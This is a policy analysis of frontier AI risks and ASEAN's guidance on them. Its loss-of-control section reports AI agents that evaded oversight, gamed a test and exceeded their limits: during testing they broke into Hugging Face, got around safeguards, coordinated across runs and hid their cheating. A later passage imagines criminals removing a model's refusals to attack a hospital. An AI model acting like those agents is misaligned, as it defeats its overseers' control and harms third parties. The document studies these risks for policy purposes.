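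The trial is evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the tasks. A participant who completed every task would therefore still have been far from making a weapon. But the trial could also understate the risk, because it included only novices, and a trained biologist might be better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking useful questions. Novices may also become better at using AI. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single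 model.

The results are a poor guide to the newest models. The trial began in June 2025, and by the time the paper appeared the following February, companies had released several more capable models. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. A risk can be reasonably foreseeable because nobody can rule it out, even if the one good experiment found no significant effect.

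### Manipulation

Bengio and colleagues found that in experiments, AI-written content could change beliefs as effectively as human writing. Real campaigns had used AI for manipulation, but the practice was not yet widespread.

In the June preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are stronger evidence than a survey of opinions because people gave up something of value.

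A ratio alone does not show how many people changed their behaviour. Tripling donors from 1 in 100 people to 3 would matter less to a campaign than tripling them from 20 to 60. Participants in an experiment have also agreed to take part, whereas a voter can close the window or ignore the message. To sway an election, a campaign would have to reach many undecided people, hold their attention and outdo opponents who may have the same tools. The effect would also have to last until polling day.

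The study makes large-scale manipulation easier to foresee, but no amount of such evidence can bring it under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because persuasion is not one of the ways of causing harm that the definition lists.

### Loss of control

The incidents of 2026 are the most direct challenge to ASEAN's "broad consensus". During testing in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share models. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They got around the test's safeguards, coordinated across runs that were supposed to be separate, and tried to hide their cheating. Their activity also reached one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

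The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, published a brief about the incident in September. According to the passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief argues that the agents pursued a goal their developers had not assigned, to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence, rather than simply making mistakes. The distinction matters because greater competence reduces random errors but could make a system better at pursuing an unwanted goal.

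Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI applies the term when humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The agents plausibly met that definition for a time, since nobody had authorised what they did and the safeguards did not contain them. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The incident does not meet it, because OpenAI stopped the agents. ASEAN's phrase "fully autonomous and independent of human constraint" is closer to the stricter definition, so the consensus may still be literally true, though a reader in 2026 could easily be falsely reassured by it.

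The panel offers two explanations. One is that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, which better isolation and monitoring could correct. The other is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Both could be true. If poor security was the main cause, other companies can learn from the incident fairly easily. If training was the main cause, a better-isolated agent would still try to escape, and a more capable one might succeed.

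The incident also does not show that AI agents could cause a catastrophe. To do so, they would have to keep operating after people tried to shut them down, obtain their own computers and money, and reach systems on which many lives depend. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that agents will remain controllable, or the successful shutdown as assurance about more capable systems. Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the international report, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

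The table applies the three standards to the evidence available in late 2026. The answers are rough judgements.

| Risk | Documented occurrence | Reasonably foreseeable | Foreseeable and material under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes for AI-assisted attacks and intrusions; no for mass harm | Yes | Probably, if the model acts without supervision |
| Biological weapon | No known attack | Yes | Probably, although the amount of help is uncertain |
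| Mass manipulation | Yes, but not yet widespread | Yes | No, because persuasion is not a listed route |
| Loss of control | Temporary and limited | Yes for limited cases; disputed for severe ones | Disputed, because the harm must pass the threshold |

An incident can change the answer in the two right-hand columns even if it causes none of the feared harm. Before July 2026, a developer could have argued that a mass escape of cooperating agents was too speculative to assess. A developer would now struggle to persuade a court or regulator that nobody could have foreseen one.

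### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for stronger evidence. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, society may be unprotected when the harm arrives.

The AI Act's history illustrates both problems. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal was poorly targeted, with no dedicated rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations after ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. But the Commission could enforce the added rules only from August 2026, so a government that had waited for ChatGPT to begin would probably have had nothing in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

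The dilemma is hard to resolve because experts can disagree widely about how likely an attack is. Suppose testing rules cost $50 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that causes $10 billion in damage. The rules are worth their cost if the chance of an attack without them is more than 1% a year, because half of 1% of $10 billion is $50 million. If one expert puts the chance at 0.1% and another at 5%, the rules are worth their cost only by the second estimate, and neither expert can point to a record of past attacks to prove the other wrong.

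Waiting for better evidence makes sense when it will arrive before the harm and the government can act on it quickly. Small cyberattacks will probably precede very large ones, so officials can learn from them. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus might come without a smaller incident first. The case for waiting is therefore weaker in biology than in cybersecurity, even though cybersecurity has stronger evidence of current danger.

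### The precautionary argument

People who want governments to act before they have proof usually rely on some version of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a well-known version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

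1. Advanced models could plausibly cause severe harm that nobody can reverse.
2. Conclusive evidence may not arrive until the harm does.
3. Some precautions cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.
4. Those precautions would work and would not create equally serious risks.

If all four are true, governments should take those precautions now. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, gives an urgent version of this argument. Bengio said that the companies building the most powerful systems admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions, and that they describe themselves as locked in a race.

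The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mainly supports the claim that severe harm is plausible. This support is strongest for cyberattacks and weak for loss of control. The claim that proof may come too late is persuasive for engineered viruses but less so for harms that build up through many small incidents.

Whether the third and fourth premises hold depends on the precaution. Requiring companies to report serious incidents costs little, and a government can repeal the rule if it proves useless. A ban on training models above a certain size could delay new medicines and security tools, and it might leave development to countries that ignore the ban. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein generalized this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. His objection defeats the slogan "better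 safe than sorry" but not the Rio version, which supports only cost-effective measures.

Another objection is that a large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any measure to prevent it. If a harm would kill everyone, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it seems to outweigh any ordinary drawback of prevention. To avoid this result, the argument must exclude harms below some level of plausibility, which brings back the question of what counts as reasonably foreseeable.

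### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Such technologies take decades to transform society because organisations have to find uses for them, change how they work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, such as in hospitals. If they are right, governments will usually have time to collect evidence and correct bad rules.

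They also argue that a capable system is dangerous only if people give it power, and that companies can limit what an AI agent may do, monitor it, and build in ways to stop it, as they already do with other software. They would rely less on training models to refuse requests as a defense against misuse, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email will go to a customer or to a victim of fraud, while an email provider can look for suspicious messages wherever they come from.

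Narayanan and Kapoor reject the probabilities that precautionary arguments often use for risks such as a takeover by misaligned AI. Nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe the way a casino can calculate the odds of roulette from the wheel, so a figure of 5% mostly expresses somebody's opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce the uncertainty through research and monitoring, and to build resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of shock. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, because a failure at one of them could then affect everybody.

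In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replied that AI spreads faster than this account allows because doctors, lawyers and programmers start using it before their institutions have decided whether they should. Bengio and colleagues' figure of at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems supports that point, although asking a chatbot for recipes doesn't give it much power. Alexander and his colleagues also objected to giving risks low priority for being "speculative", since every new danger is speculative before it first occurs.

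The Hugging Face incident raises a different difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor because the agents did their damage during a test inside OpenAI, where slow adoption by hospitals and banks offered no protection. They could answer that OpenAI had not properly isolated and monitored its agents, and that these are the ordinary controls they recommend. The UN panel's first explanation supports this answer, but its second does not, because an agent that understands the controls and plans around them is unlike the electrical grid or any earlier software. One incident is not enough to show which explanation matters more, but several similar incidents at companies with good security would favour the second.

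The two sides disagree less about what to do first. Reporting incidents is a small enough burden for a cautious precautionary argument to justify, and it provides the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor want. At a meeting of leaders in October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), Wong said that some failures reveal significant risks "even if no actual harm has occurred" and may not trigger existing reporting requirements. Participating countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share. Their records would then include cases where someone stopped an AI agent before it caused harm, which would not count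 under a standard of documented harm.

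## The ASEAN guide and the argument from low regional use

The summary at the front of ASEAN's guide describes frontier and systemic risks as "not widespread in ASEAN at this time". This suggests an argument that guidance can wait because people in the region make little use of the most advanced models, so the risks are low. The argument holds for harms that people suffer through their own use of a model, but not for attacks from other countries.

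### What the guide asks ASEAN to do

Member states may apply the guide "on a voluntary basis", and it does not change anyone's rights or duties under national law. All ten states that belonged to ASEAN in January 2025 developed it together, but they differ greatly in their ability to act on it. Singapore, whose media regulator chairs the working group behind the guide, already had a toolkit for testing language models, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages and official guidelines on securing AI systems. Cambodia agreed only in January 2026 to develop a model for Khmer, its official language, with Japan's help, according to The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative*. Any measure that both governments can carry out will probably be modest. This may be why the guide calls its proposals "areas for ASEAN to explore" and mostly suggests sharing or encouraging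 something.

The nine recommendations cover accountability, data, development and deployment, incident reporting, testing, security, content provenance, safety and alignment research, and AI for public good. Only one of their 14 proposals mentions frontier risks by name. In it, ASEAN suggests guidelines on secure design that "should consider frontier risks related to security". The two examples are phishing messages and computer code produced by AI. The guide also lists phishing as a present risk, so even this proposal mostly concerns something that already happens.

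Several other proposals could help with frontier risks, depending on how officials carry them out. One is for ASEAN to develop a common understanding of what an incident is and how organisations should track, document and report it. The guide defines an incident as a case where a system fails to perform as intended, or causes unintended harm, and the harm is severe enough. It suggests borrowing terms from cybersecurity and from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that has worked on defining AI incidents. It also proposes matching the reporting burden to the severity of the incident.

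Suppose an AI agent that a foreign company is testing breaks into a Vietnamese firm's server in Ho Chi Minh City, and staff disconnect the agent before it takes anything. The break-in might not count as an incident because it caused no severe harm. The guide is also aimed at "organisations deploying AI systems", but the Vietnamese firm has deployed nothing, and the company running the test is abroad. The guide does mention reporting vulnerabilities before any incident occurs, and officials could extend this to near misses like this one.

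On testing, ASEAN would develop regional benchmarks that reflect Southeast Asia's languages, cultures and values, and agree on a list of preferred tools. A benchmark of cultural sensitivity does not show whether a model can assist with a biological weapon, but testing in the region's languages also matters for safety. A developer in California may thoroughly test whether its model refuses dangerous requests in English, but hardly test this in Khmer or Lao. Southeast Asian testers could check refusals in those languages better than almost anyone else. Project Moonshot, the open-source Singaporean toolkit that the guide features, already automates red teaming and could be a starting point.

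The security section looks most relevant to AI-assisted hacking. ASEAN would share good practice on bug bounties (payments to people who find and report security flaws), circulate information on attackers' methods, and write the guidelines on secure design. Most of this concerns organisations that develop or use generative AI. A provincial hospital with ten-year-old computers and no AI would gain little from advice on deploying a chatbot securely, but it may be easier to attack than a bank with a chatbot and a security team.

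Content provenance means technical ways of showing where an image, recording or text came from. It mainly addresses deepfakes and disinformation. The drafters acknowledge that people can alter some watermarks and remove identifying data from files. Labels would do nothing against a biological attack and little against a model that persuades people in private conversation, since those people may already know they are talking to AI.

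For safety and alignment research, ASEAN would bring researchers together and connect national AI safety institutes with one another and with the international discussion. This is probably the easiest way for a country such as Laos to learn what Singaporean or British testers have found, because the country would need people who can read a technical report rather than run the tests.

None of the 14 proposals expressly includes tests or thresholds for dangerous capabilities, or plans to protect hospitals and power companies from AI-assisted attacks. The drafters consulted experts from Accenture, a consulting firm that sells AI services and so has a commercial reason to prefer light rules. Its own programme is one of the guide's four case studies. But nothing in the text shows that Accenture influenced the treatment of frontier risks, and independent scientists assessed loss of control similarly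 at the time.

### What is "not widespread"?

The sentence in the guide's summary mentions frontier and systemic risks, then the highly advanced models that pose them, and ends "but which are not widespread in ASEAN at this time". Grammatically, "which" could refer to the risks or to the models.

If "widespread" refers to the risks, it is a strange word. Scams can be widespread because they happen many times in many places. But a pandemic that someone started with a model's help would begin once, and guidance on preventing it would be useless by the time it was widespread.

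If "widespread" refers to the models, its meaning is unclear for a product that people use through a web browser. A model that runs in Oregon is available in Jakarta as soon as its developer accepts Indonesian customers, and people can download open-weight models almost anywhere. If "highly advanced" means models that did not yet exist in January 2025, the words "in ASEAN" add nothing, because those models were not widespread in Europe or America either.

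The sentence may mean that few people in the region used such models. Juwita (2025) seems to have read it in roughly this way in the Jakarta Post article *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*, which reported that "the technology" was not yet widespread across the region. Only this reading makes the sentence an argument from low use, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guide. The introduction describes "widespread and growing use" of generative AI by companies and individuals, and a later section mentions the "increasing prevalence" of models from outside suppliers. Perhaps ordinary use was common while use of the most advanced models was rare, but the guide gives no figures for either.

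The guide's page on frontier and systemic risks does not mention regional use at all. Its reasons for caution are scientific: experts disagree about loss of control, and there is too little research to assess AI's effects on society rigorously. The argument from low use therefore rests on one clause in a summary, and it would be unfair to treat it as ASEAN's settled view. It still deserves a proper test, since any government with few AI developers could make it. Written out, it has three premises:

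1. The risk that advanced models pose to a region depends on how much people there use them.
2. People in ASEAN make little use of them.
3. Governments will have time to write guidance once use increases.

### How much people in Southeast Asia use AI

The ASEAN Foundation, which ASEAN set up, has studied AI use among students, educators and parents in ten member states, with support from Google's philanthropic arm. Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026) reports that almost 90% of students and about 82% of educators in Vietnam used generative AI. The article describes high use across the region but gives percentages only for Vietnam.

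Students and teachers have particular reasons to use a chatbot, so these figures do not represent the whole population. If students and teachers made up a fifth of a country's 100 million people, and nine in ten of them used generative AI but nobody else did, only 18% of the population would use it, though that would still be 18 million people. The findings also appeared a year after the guide, so they do not measure how many students used AI when ASEAN wrote it.

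Large companies in ASEAN are ahead of small ones in adopting AI. The Nation cites a McKinsey survey in which almost two-thirds of large companies in the region had begun to adopt it at scale. In a declaration of November 2026, ASEAN's leaders attributed small companies' slower adoption to limited awareness, poor data, a lack of skills, high costs and uneven infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*.

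| Country or region | Measure | Figure | Source | Main limitation as evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Students who use generative AI | Almost 90% | Vietnam Investment Review | Covers one group |
| Vietnam | Educators who use generative AI | About 82% | Vietnam Investment Review | Covers one group |
| ASEAN | Large companies that have begun adopting AI at scale | Almost two-thirds | The Nation | Leaves out small companies |
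| Thailand | Budget plan to bring AI into education, agriculture and other sectors | $774 million | The Nation | Measures planned spending |
| Singapore | Agreements with technology companies, including Google and OpenAI | At least $234 million | The Nation | Measures investment |

None of these figures shows which models people used. A student who opens a free chatbot may get the company's best model or a much cheaper one, and a company that has adopted AI may use it only to predict how much stock to order. So the claim that few people in the region use the most advanced models could be true. But use of generative AI in general is no longer low in Vietnamese classrooms, and probably isn't in the region's large companies either.

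Better surveys of AI use would still not show how large the risk is, because one determined attacker can raise the risk of a biological attack more than a million students who use the same model to correct their essays.

### Building, using, hosting and being attacked

A region can be exposed to advanced AI in four ways. Its companies can build the models, its people can use them, it can host the data centres that run them, and people elsewhere can use them to attack it. Low local use reduces only some of these exposures.

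Southeast Asian organisations build language models, but none near the frontier. The Thai government is investing about $3 million in ThaiLLM, an open-source model for Thai, while a leading system costs hundreds of millions to develop. For now, accidents inside frontier laboratories will therefore start outside the region. Their effects can still spread to other countries, since the OpenAI agents that escaped a test in July 2026 broke into another company's systems.

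Harm from using a model grows with the number of users, while harm from an outside attack depends on the attackers and the defences:

Expected harm from use = users × chance of harm per user × average loss

Expected harm from attacks = attempts × chance of success × average loss

Suppose 10 million people in a country ask chatbots for medical advice, and each year one in 100,000 of them suffers a serious injury because of a false answer. That makes 100 injuries a year, and with a tenth as many users there would be ten. Suppose also that 50 criminal groups around the world each have a 2% chance per year of using a model to shut down a hospital network in that country. The country can expect an average of one shutdown a year, even if all its doctors and patients stop using chatbots.

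Low use could even make attacks more damaging, because a hospital with no access to advanced models cannot use them for its own defence.

Attackers may prefer rich targets with many connected systems, and parts of Southeast Asia may have few of these. If so, the risk depends on how much of an economy is online rather than on how many people use AI. ASEAN is going online quickly. Vietnam Investment Review reports a projection that the region's digital economy will grow from $300 billion to $1 trillion by 2030.

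Member states are also connecting their power grids. Daily Tribune's *Marcos cites DEFA, power grid as chairship milestones* (2026) reports plans for the first undersea cable to carry electricity between Sabah in Malaysia and Mindanao in the Philippines. The cable would let either side help the other in a shortage. But without good safeguards, an attack on one grid might also cause failures in the other, which would be a systemic risk in the financial sense.

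Language has probably offered the region some protection from AI-written scams, because leading models performed worse in Vietnamese and Thai than in English. ASEAN wants better models for the region's languages so that more people can benefit from AI, but those models will also be more useful to scammers.

Hosting data centres depends little on local use of AI. The Nation reports that Malaysia has more than 140 data-centre projects finished or under construction, with combined investment of over $6 billion. A data centre needs local electricity and usually water for cooling, wherever its customers are. One that stores the weights of an advanced model could also attract thieves. But hosting gives a government some influence, because it can attach conditions to a building permit or a grid connection.

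Officials in the region are already preparing for AI-assisted attacks. Before the ASEAN summit in Manila in November 2026, the Philippine government added security checks to the media centre's network because of AI-powered threats, according to Daily Tribune's *DICT flags AI cyber risks to ASEAN summit* (2026). The checks slowed the wireless internet and frustrated journalists. An official confirmed that nobody had identified a specific threat. Governments tighten security at most summits, so this is weak evidence that such attacks are increasing, but it shows that officials will accept some inconvenience to prevent a harm that has not yet occurred.

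| Exposure | Example | Does low local use reduce it? | What governments in the region can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | An agent escapes during a developer's test | No, although having no frontier developer does | Local laboratories |
| Using | A patient follows false medical advice | Yes | Products that people buy and use locally |
| Hosting | Data centres strain the water supply | Only slightly, if most customers are abroad | Permits, power, water and physical security |
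| Attack from elsewhere | Foreign hackers shut down a hospital network | No, and it may weaken defence | Defence and emergency response |

### Whether guidance can wait

Waiting would be fairly safe if governments could write guidance faster than the risks grew. ASEAN formed its working group on AI in March 2024, according to IMDA, and published the guide ten months later. Newer models can far surpass a leading model in less time than that, so a regional guide could be somewhat out of date when it appears. A guide is also among the quickest things governments can produce, and training investigators and emergency staff takes longer.

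Use is also unlikely to stay low, because ASEAN is trying to increase it. In their November declaration, ASEAN leaders called for affordable AI tools and training for small companies. Baharudin (2026) reports in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* that Singapore will continue this work when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. Piti Srisangnam, the ASEAN Foundation's executive director, said that AI use was growing "faster than our systems' ability to guide it". In Vietnam, for example, only about a quarter of students had received formal training in AI. If governments promote AI now but postpone guidance until more people use it, the guidance will almost certainly arrive late.

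The guide also does not specify what would end the deferral. It could have set a review date or named an event, such as the first AI-assisted attack on a power company or a test result showing that a model had reached a certain level of ability. The guide does include an example of regular revision, in its description of how Singapore's cybersecurity agency keeps its own AI guidelines up to date. Without a date or an event, officials who disagree about whether to end the deferral have nothing in the text to settle the question.

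### Better reasons to defer

A more persuasive argument for deferral than low use is that many governments have few people who understand AI. The ASEAN Foundation found that institutional capacity is uneven across the region. If a ministry had six AI specialists and two of them spent a year writing rules for frontier developers, a third of its expertise that year would go to regulating companies that might not have an office in the country.

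Such rules would also cover no domestic developers. A compute threshold copied from the EU would not cover PhoGPT or similar models. It would apply mainly to American and Chinese companies, which might ignore a small country or release their models there later than elsewhere.

Meanwhile, people are losing money to fraud. In May 2026, ASEAN's leaders discussed help for victims of online scams and the connection between cybercrime and human trafficking, according to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN enhances fight against cybercrime, online scams* (2026). Officials who regularly hear from fraud victims need a good reason to spend time on AI that might one day escape human control.

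Copied rules also take companies time and money to follow. A small exporter that builds a chatbot on a foreign model might have to obtain technical documents from a developer that doesn't respond to its requests. The rules may also need revising. A country that adopted the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 2024 would now have to decide whether to follow advice to raise it.

Together, these are good reasons to leave most rules for frontier developers to the places where those developers work. A country with no frontier developers does not need its own compute threshold or laboratory for testing biological weapons risks, if it can get results from those who run such tests. The argument that foreign companies would ignore the rules is weaker for ASEAN as a whole than for one member. Laos alone has little influence over OpenAI, but ASEAN has more than 660 million people, more than the EU.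 Its members could jointly ask developers to share test results and warn them promptly about incidents, although the region's lower spending power limits its influence.

Scarce staff and a lack of domestic developers do not justify postponing preparation for attacks. A government can name an official for foreign developers to call at night if one of their AI agents attacks a local company, and that official need not be an expert in biology. Offline backups protect a hospital from ordinary criminals as well as from AI agents, so they are worth buying even if the worst attacks never come. This kind of preparation also takes the least away from work on present harms.

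Much of it fits under ASEAN's existing proposals on incidents and security, so the guide postpones less than the heading "for future consideration" suggests. But officials may carry out those proposals with only the six present risks in mind. For example, they might design an incident form with no space for near misses, or write security advice only for companies that have deployed AI.

### What ASEAN has done since January 2025

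ASEAN addressed one of its "long-term" risks, the environmental effects of AI, within a year. According to Free Malaysia Today, ASEAN's digital ministers met in Hanoi in January 2026 and welcomed the adoption of a Guide for Sustainable Data Centre Development, which Malaysia had initiated.

The main new institution is the ASEAN AI Safety Network. ASEAN adopted its founding declaration at a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). Two months earlier, ASEAN's secretary-general had called the planned network a "crucial step" towards institutionalising AI safety (Kao, 2025, *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*). The network's secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

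The network will support ASEAN's senior digital officials and the working group on AI. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists its tasks as pooling expertise, guiding policy, promoting good practice and working with universities, companies and other outside partners. These tasks don't include inspection or enforcement, so the network probably cannot make a developer hand over its test results. It could still be very useful to members with few specialists if its staff can interpret results from elsewhere and pass on warnings quickly.

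It is less certain whether the ASEAN AI Safety Network will work on frontier risks. "Safety" can mean preventing loss of control or making sure a bank's chatbot gives correct answers. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described the network's purpose as cooperation on training, regulatory preparedness and safeguards, which could cover either meaning. Malaysia also counted the network among its priority economic projects for its year as ASEAN chair, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025).

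ASEAN's work on cybersecurity addresses attacks from elsewhere more directly. The leaders' statement of May 2026 welcomed a cybersecurity strategy for 2026 to 2030 and progress on a regional computer emergency response team, which shares information about threats among member states. ASEAN was also developing a guide to anti-scam policies. According to Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework*, the region's banking associations agreed in November to cooperate against AI-driven cyberattacks and draft a common baseline for AI governance. They will also hold information-sharing workshops on fraud twice a year instead of once. More frequent workshops will help, but criminals can change their methods within days, so banks will need faster ways to warn one another between workshops.

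On 17 November 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, highlighted the launch of a Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership on emerging risks from the rapid development of AI (Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026)). A day earlier, The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reported that Malaysia had proposed similar ASEAN cooperation with China. Working with both countries could give ASEAN access to more expertise, but it could also leave the region with two sets of tests and definitions, particularly for "loss of control", which may have a broader meaning in Chinese. Officials would then have to agree on their own definitions before they could compare test results.

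Among the member states, Singapore has pressed hardest for international rules. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution to manage AI risks (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). Lee (2026) reports in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that another minister, Tan Kiat How, saw room for agreement on evaluation and incident reporting even among countries that regulate AI differently. Other members may not share these positions. But Singapore chairs both ASEAN and its working group on AI in 2027, so it will be well placed to propose revising the guide. None of ASEAN's announcements since January 2025 has included a revision.

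## How countries without frontier developers write these risks into policy

ASEAN's guide names frontier and systemic risks but leaves them for later. A government without frontier developers has at least four other options. It can leave the risks out, copy a foreign definition, set a condition that triggers duties, or rely on international reporting and testing. Texts from the African Union (AU), India, Brazil, Vietnam and Singapore illustrate these five choices, though most governments combine several.

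| Choice | Text | Status | Treatment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | AU Continental AI Strategy, 2024 | Non-binding strategy for member states | Discusses bias, job losses, disinformation and safety standards, without a separate category for frontier models |
| Name them for later study | India's AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Voluntary guidance | Lists "loss of control" and "systemic risks", without thresholds |
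| Copy a foreign definition | Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies | Defines "systemic risk" for general-purpose and generative systems |
| Set a trigger | Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, 2025 | Statute in force since March 2026 | Sorts systems into three risk levels by the harm they could do |
| Join international work | Singapore's frameworks of 2024 and 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Calls for research on safety and alignment; the later framework covers AI agents |

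### A hospital attack with a downloaded model

Suppose a gang downloads a foreign company's open-weight model. The gang alters the weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests, and runs it on rented servers in its own country. Over one weekend, the model finds an outdated server at a public hospital, copies staff passwords and encrypts the patient records. The hospital has to divert ambulances for nine days, and two patients die on the longer journeys.

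The government can affect how well the hospital prepares, how quickly other hospitals hear about the method, and whether anyone compensates the families. But no wording of the policy can take the model away from the gang, and a court order against the developer would not bring the records back, because the developer cannot see the attack or shut down the gang's copy.

### Leaving the risks out

The African Union's strategy focuses on developing and using AI for African priorities while limiting harms such as discrimination and job losses. It has no legal force until a member state turns it into national law. A state can follow it without information about frontier models, regardless of whether their developers are abroad.

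Leaving frontier risks out of policy makes little difference to the gang's punishment, because the attack is still a crime. States that have joined the African Union's Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data in force since 2023, must criminalise attacks on computer systems. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a model planned the attack.

It makes more difference before the attack. A health ministry that based its plans on the strategy would have good reason to check a diagnostic tool for bias, but little reason to expect that four criminals with a downloaded model could soon do the work of twenty. The ministry might leave the outdated server in place for another three years because nobody had attacked it yet.

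### Naming them for later study

India's technology ministry published guidelines in November 2025 that list malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. The ministry chose to rely mainly on existing laws. It recommended a national database of AI incidents, a risk assessment framework based on evidence of harm in India, and research by an AI safety institute.

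In these guidelines, the ministry uses "systemic risk" in another sense, to mean disruption of the AI supply chain, for instance because a few companies dominate the market or because of tension between states. This is closest to the financial sense, and it suits a country that buys much of its AI from abroad. If a foreign supplier withdrew a model that banks and ministries depended on, thousands of services could fail on the same day, even if the model had no dangerous abilities.

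The guidelines put no duty on the hospital or the developer. However, India's cybersecurity rules require organisations, including the hospital, to report attacks to the national response team within six hours. This requirement applies even when the developer is abroad.

The government most needs accurate incident reports, but these are hard to get. Encrypted files look much the same whether a person or a model planned the attack, so investigators may have to seize the gang's servers to find out which it was. Without the servers, officials would probably record the attack as ordinary extortion. If they waited for documented Indian cases before adding any duties, the gaps in their database would prolong the wait.

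### Copying a foreign definition

Brazil's bill comes closest to EU law. The Senate's version defines systemic risk as the potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative AI system with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. The senators used the EU's term but left out two parts of its definition, the comparison with the most advanced models and the reference to a regional market.

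This changes the result in some hard cases. An outdated recruitment model that rejects 200,000 applicants because of their names falls outside the EU definition, but it could meet Brazil's because discrimination on that scale affects fundamental rights. The gang's model could also qualify, since Brazil's constitution protects life and health. But the broader wording gives officials less help in deciding which models to examine first.

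Brazil's bill would require developers to test for foreseeable risks and reduce them before release. To check compliance, officials would need documents and test results that often only the developer has. The best reason to copy a foreign definition is that a company already preparing such documents for the EU could send them to Brazil at little extra cost.

A developer with no office in Brazil might ignore the request. Under the Senate's text, a company can be fined up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, with a maximum of 50 million reais per violation. A developer that gives away its weights on a foreign website may have no revenue in Brazil. Officials could more easily enforce the rules against a Brazilian company that built the model into a product, but in the hospital case no such company exists.

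Copying a compute threshold would add another weakness, because the gang may prefer a small distilled model that could run on cheap servers and fall below the threshold.

### Setting a trigger

A trigger imposes duties only when a stated condition is met. In Vietnam, a supplier's duties depend on whether its system is high, medium or low risk. The prime minister issues the list of high-risk systems, so the government can extend it without a vote in the National Assembly. A foreign company that supplies a high-risk system must have a legal contact point in Vietnam.

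That contact point is useful if the hospital buys a faulty diagnostic system from abroad, because officials know whom to call. It doesn't help against the gang, because the classification works only when somebody supplies or uses a system openly, and criminals will not classify their own tools. A developer that only posted the weights online could also argue that it had supplied nothing in Vietnam.

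A country in this position could write a different trigger, one that imposes duties on defenders. For example, a rule could take effect when a recognised institute reports that a downloadable model can complete a full attack on a simulated company network. Every hospital with more than 200 beds would then have 90 days to install urgent security updates and prove that it could restore its records from an offline copy. If 300 hospitals each needed $40,000 for this, the government would have to budget $12 million.

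Such a rule binds organisations inside the country, so it does not depend on the foreign developer's cooperation. But officials would need to hear about the test result promptly and decide in advance which institutes they trusted. They would also have to pay for the work, because a hospital with no money for new computers could not carry out the order.

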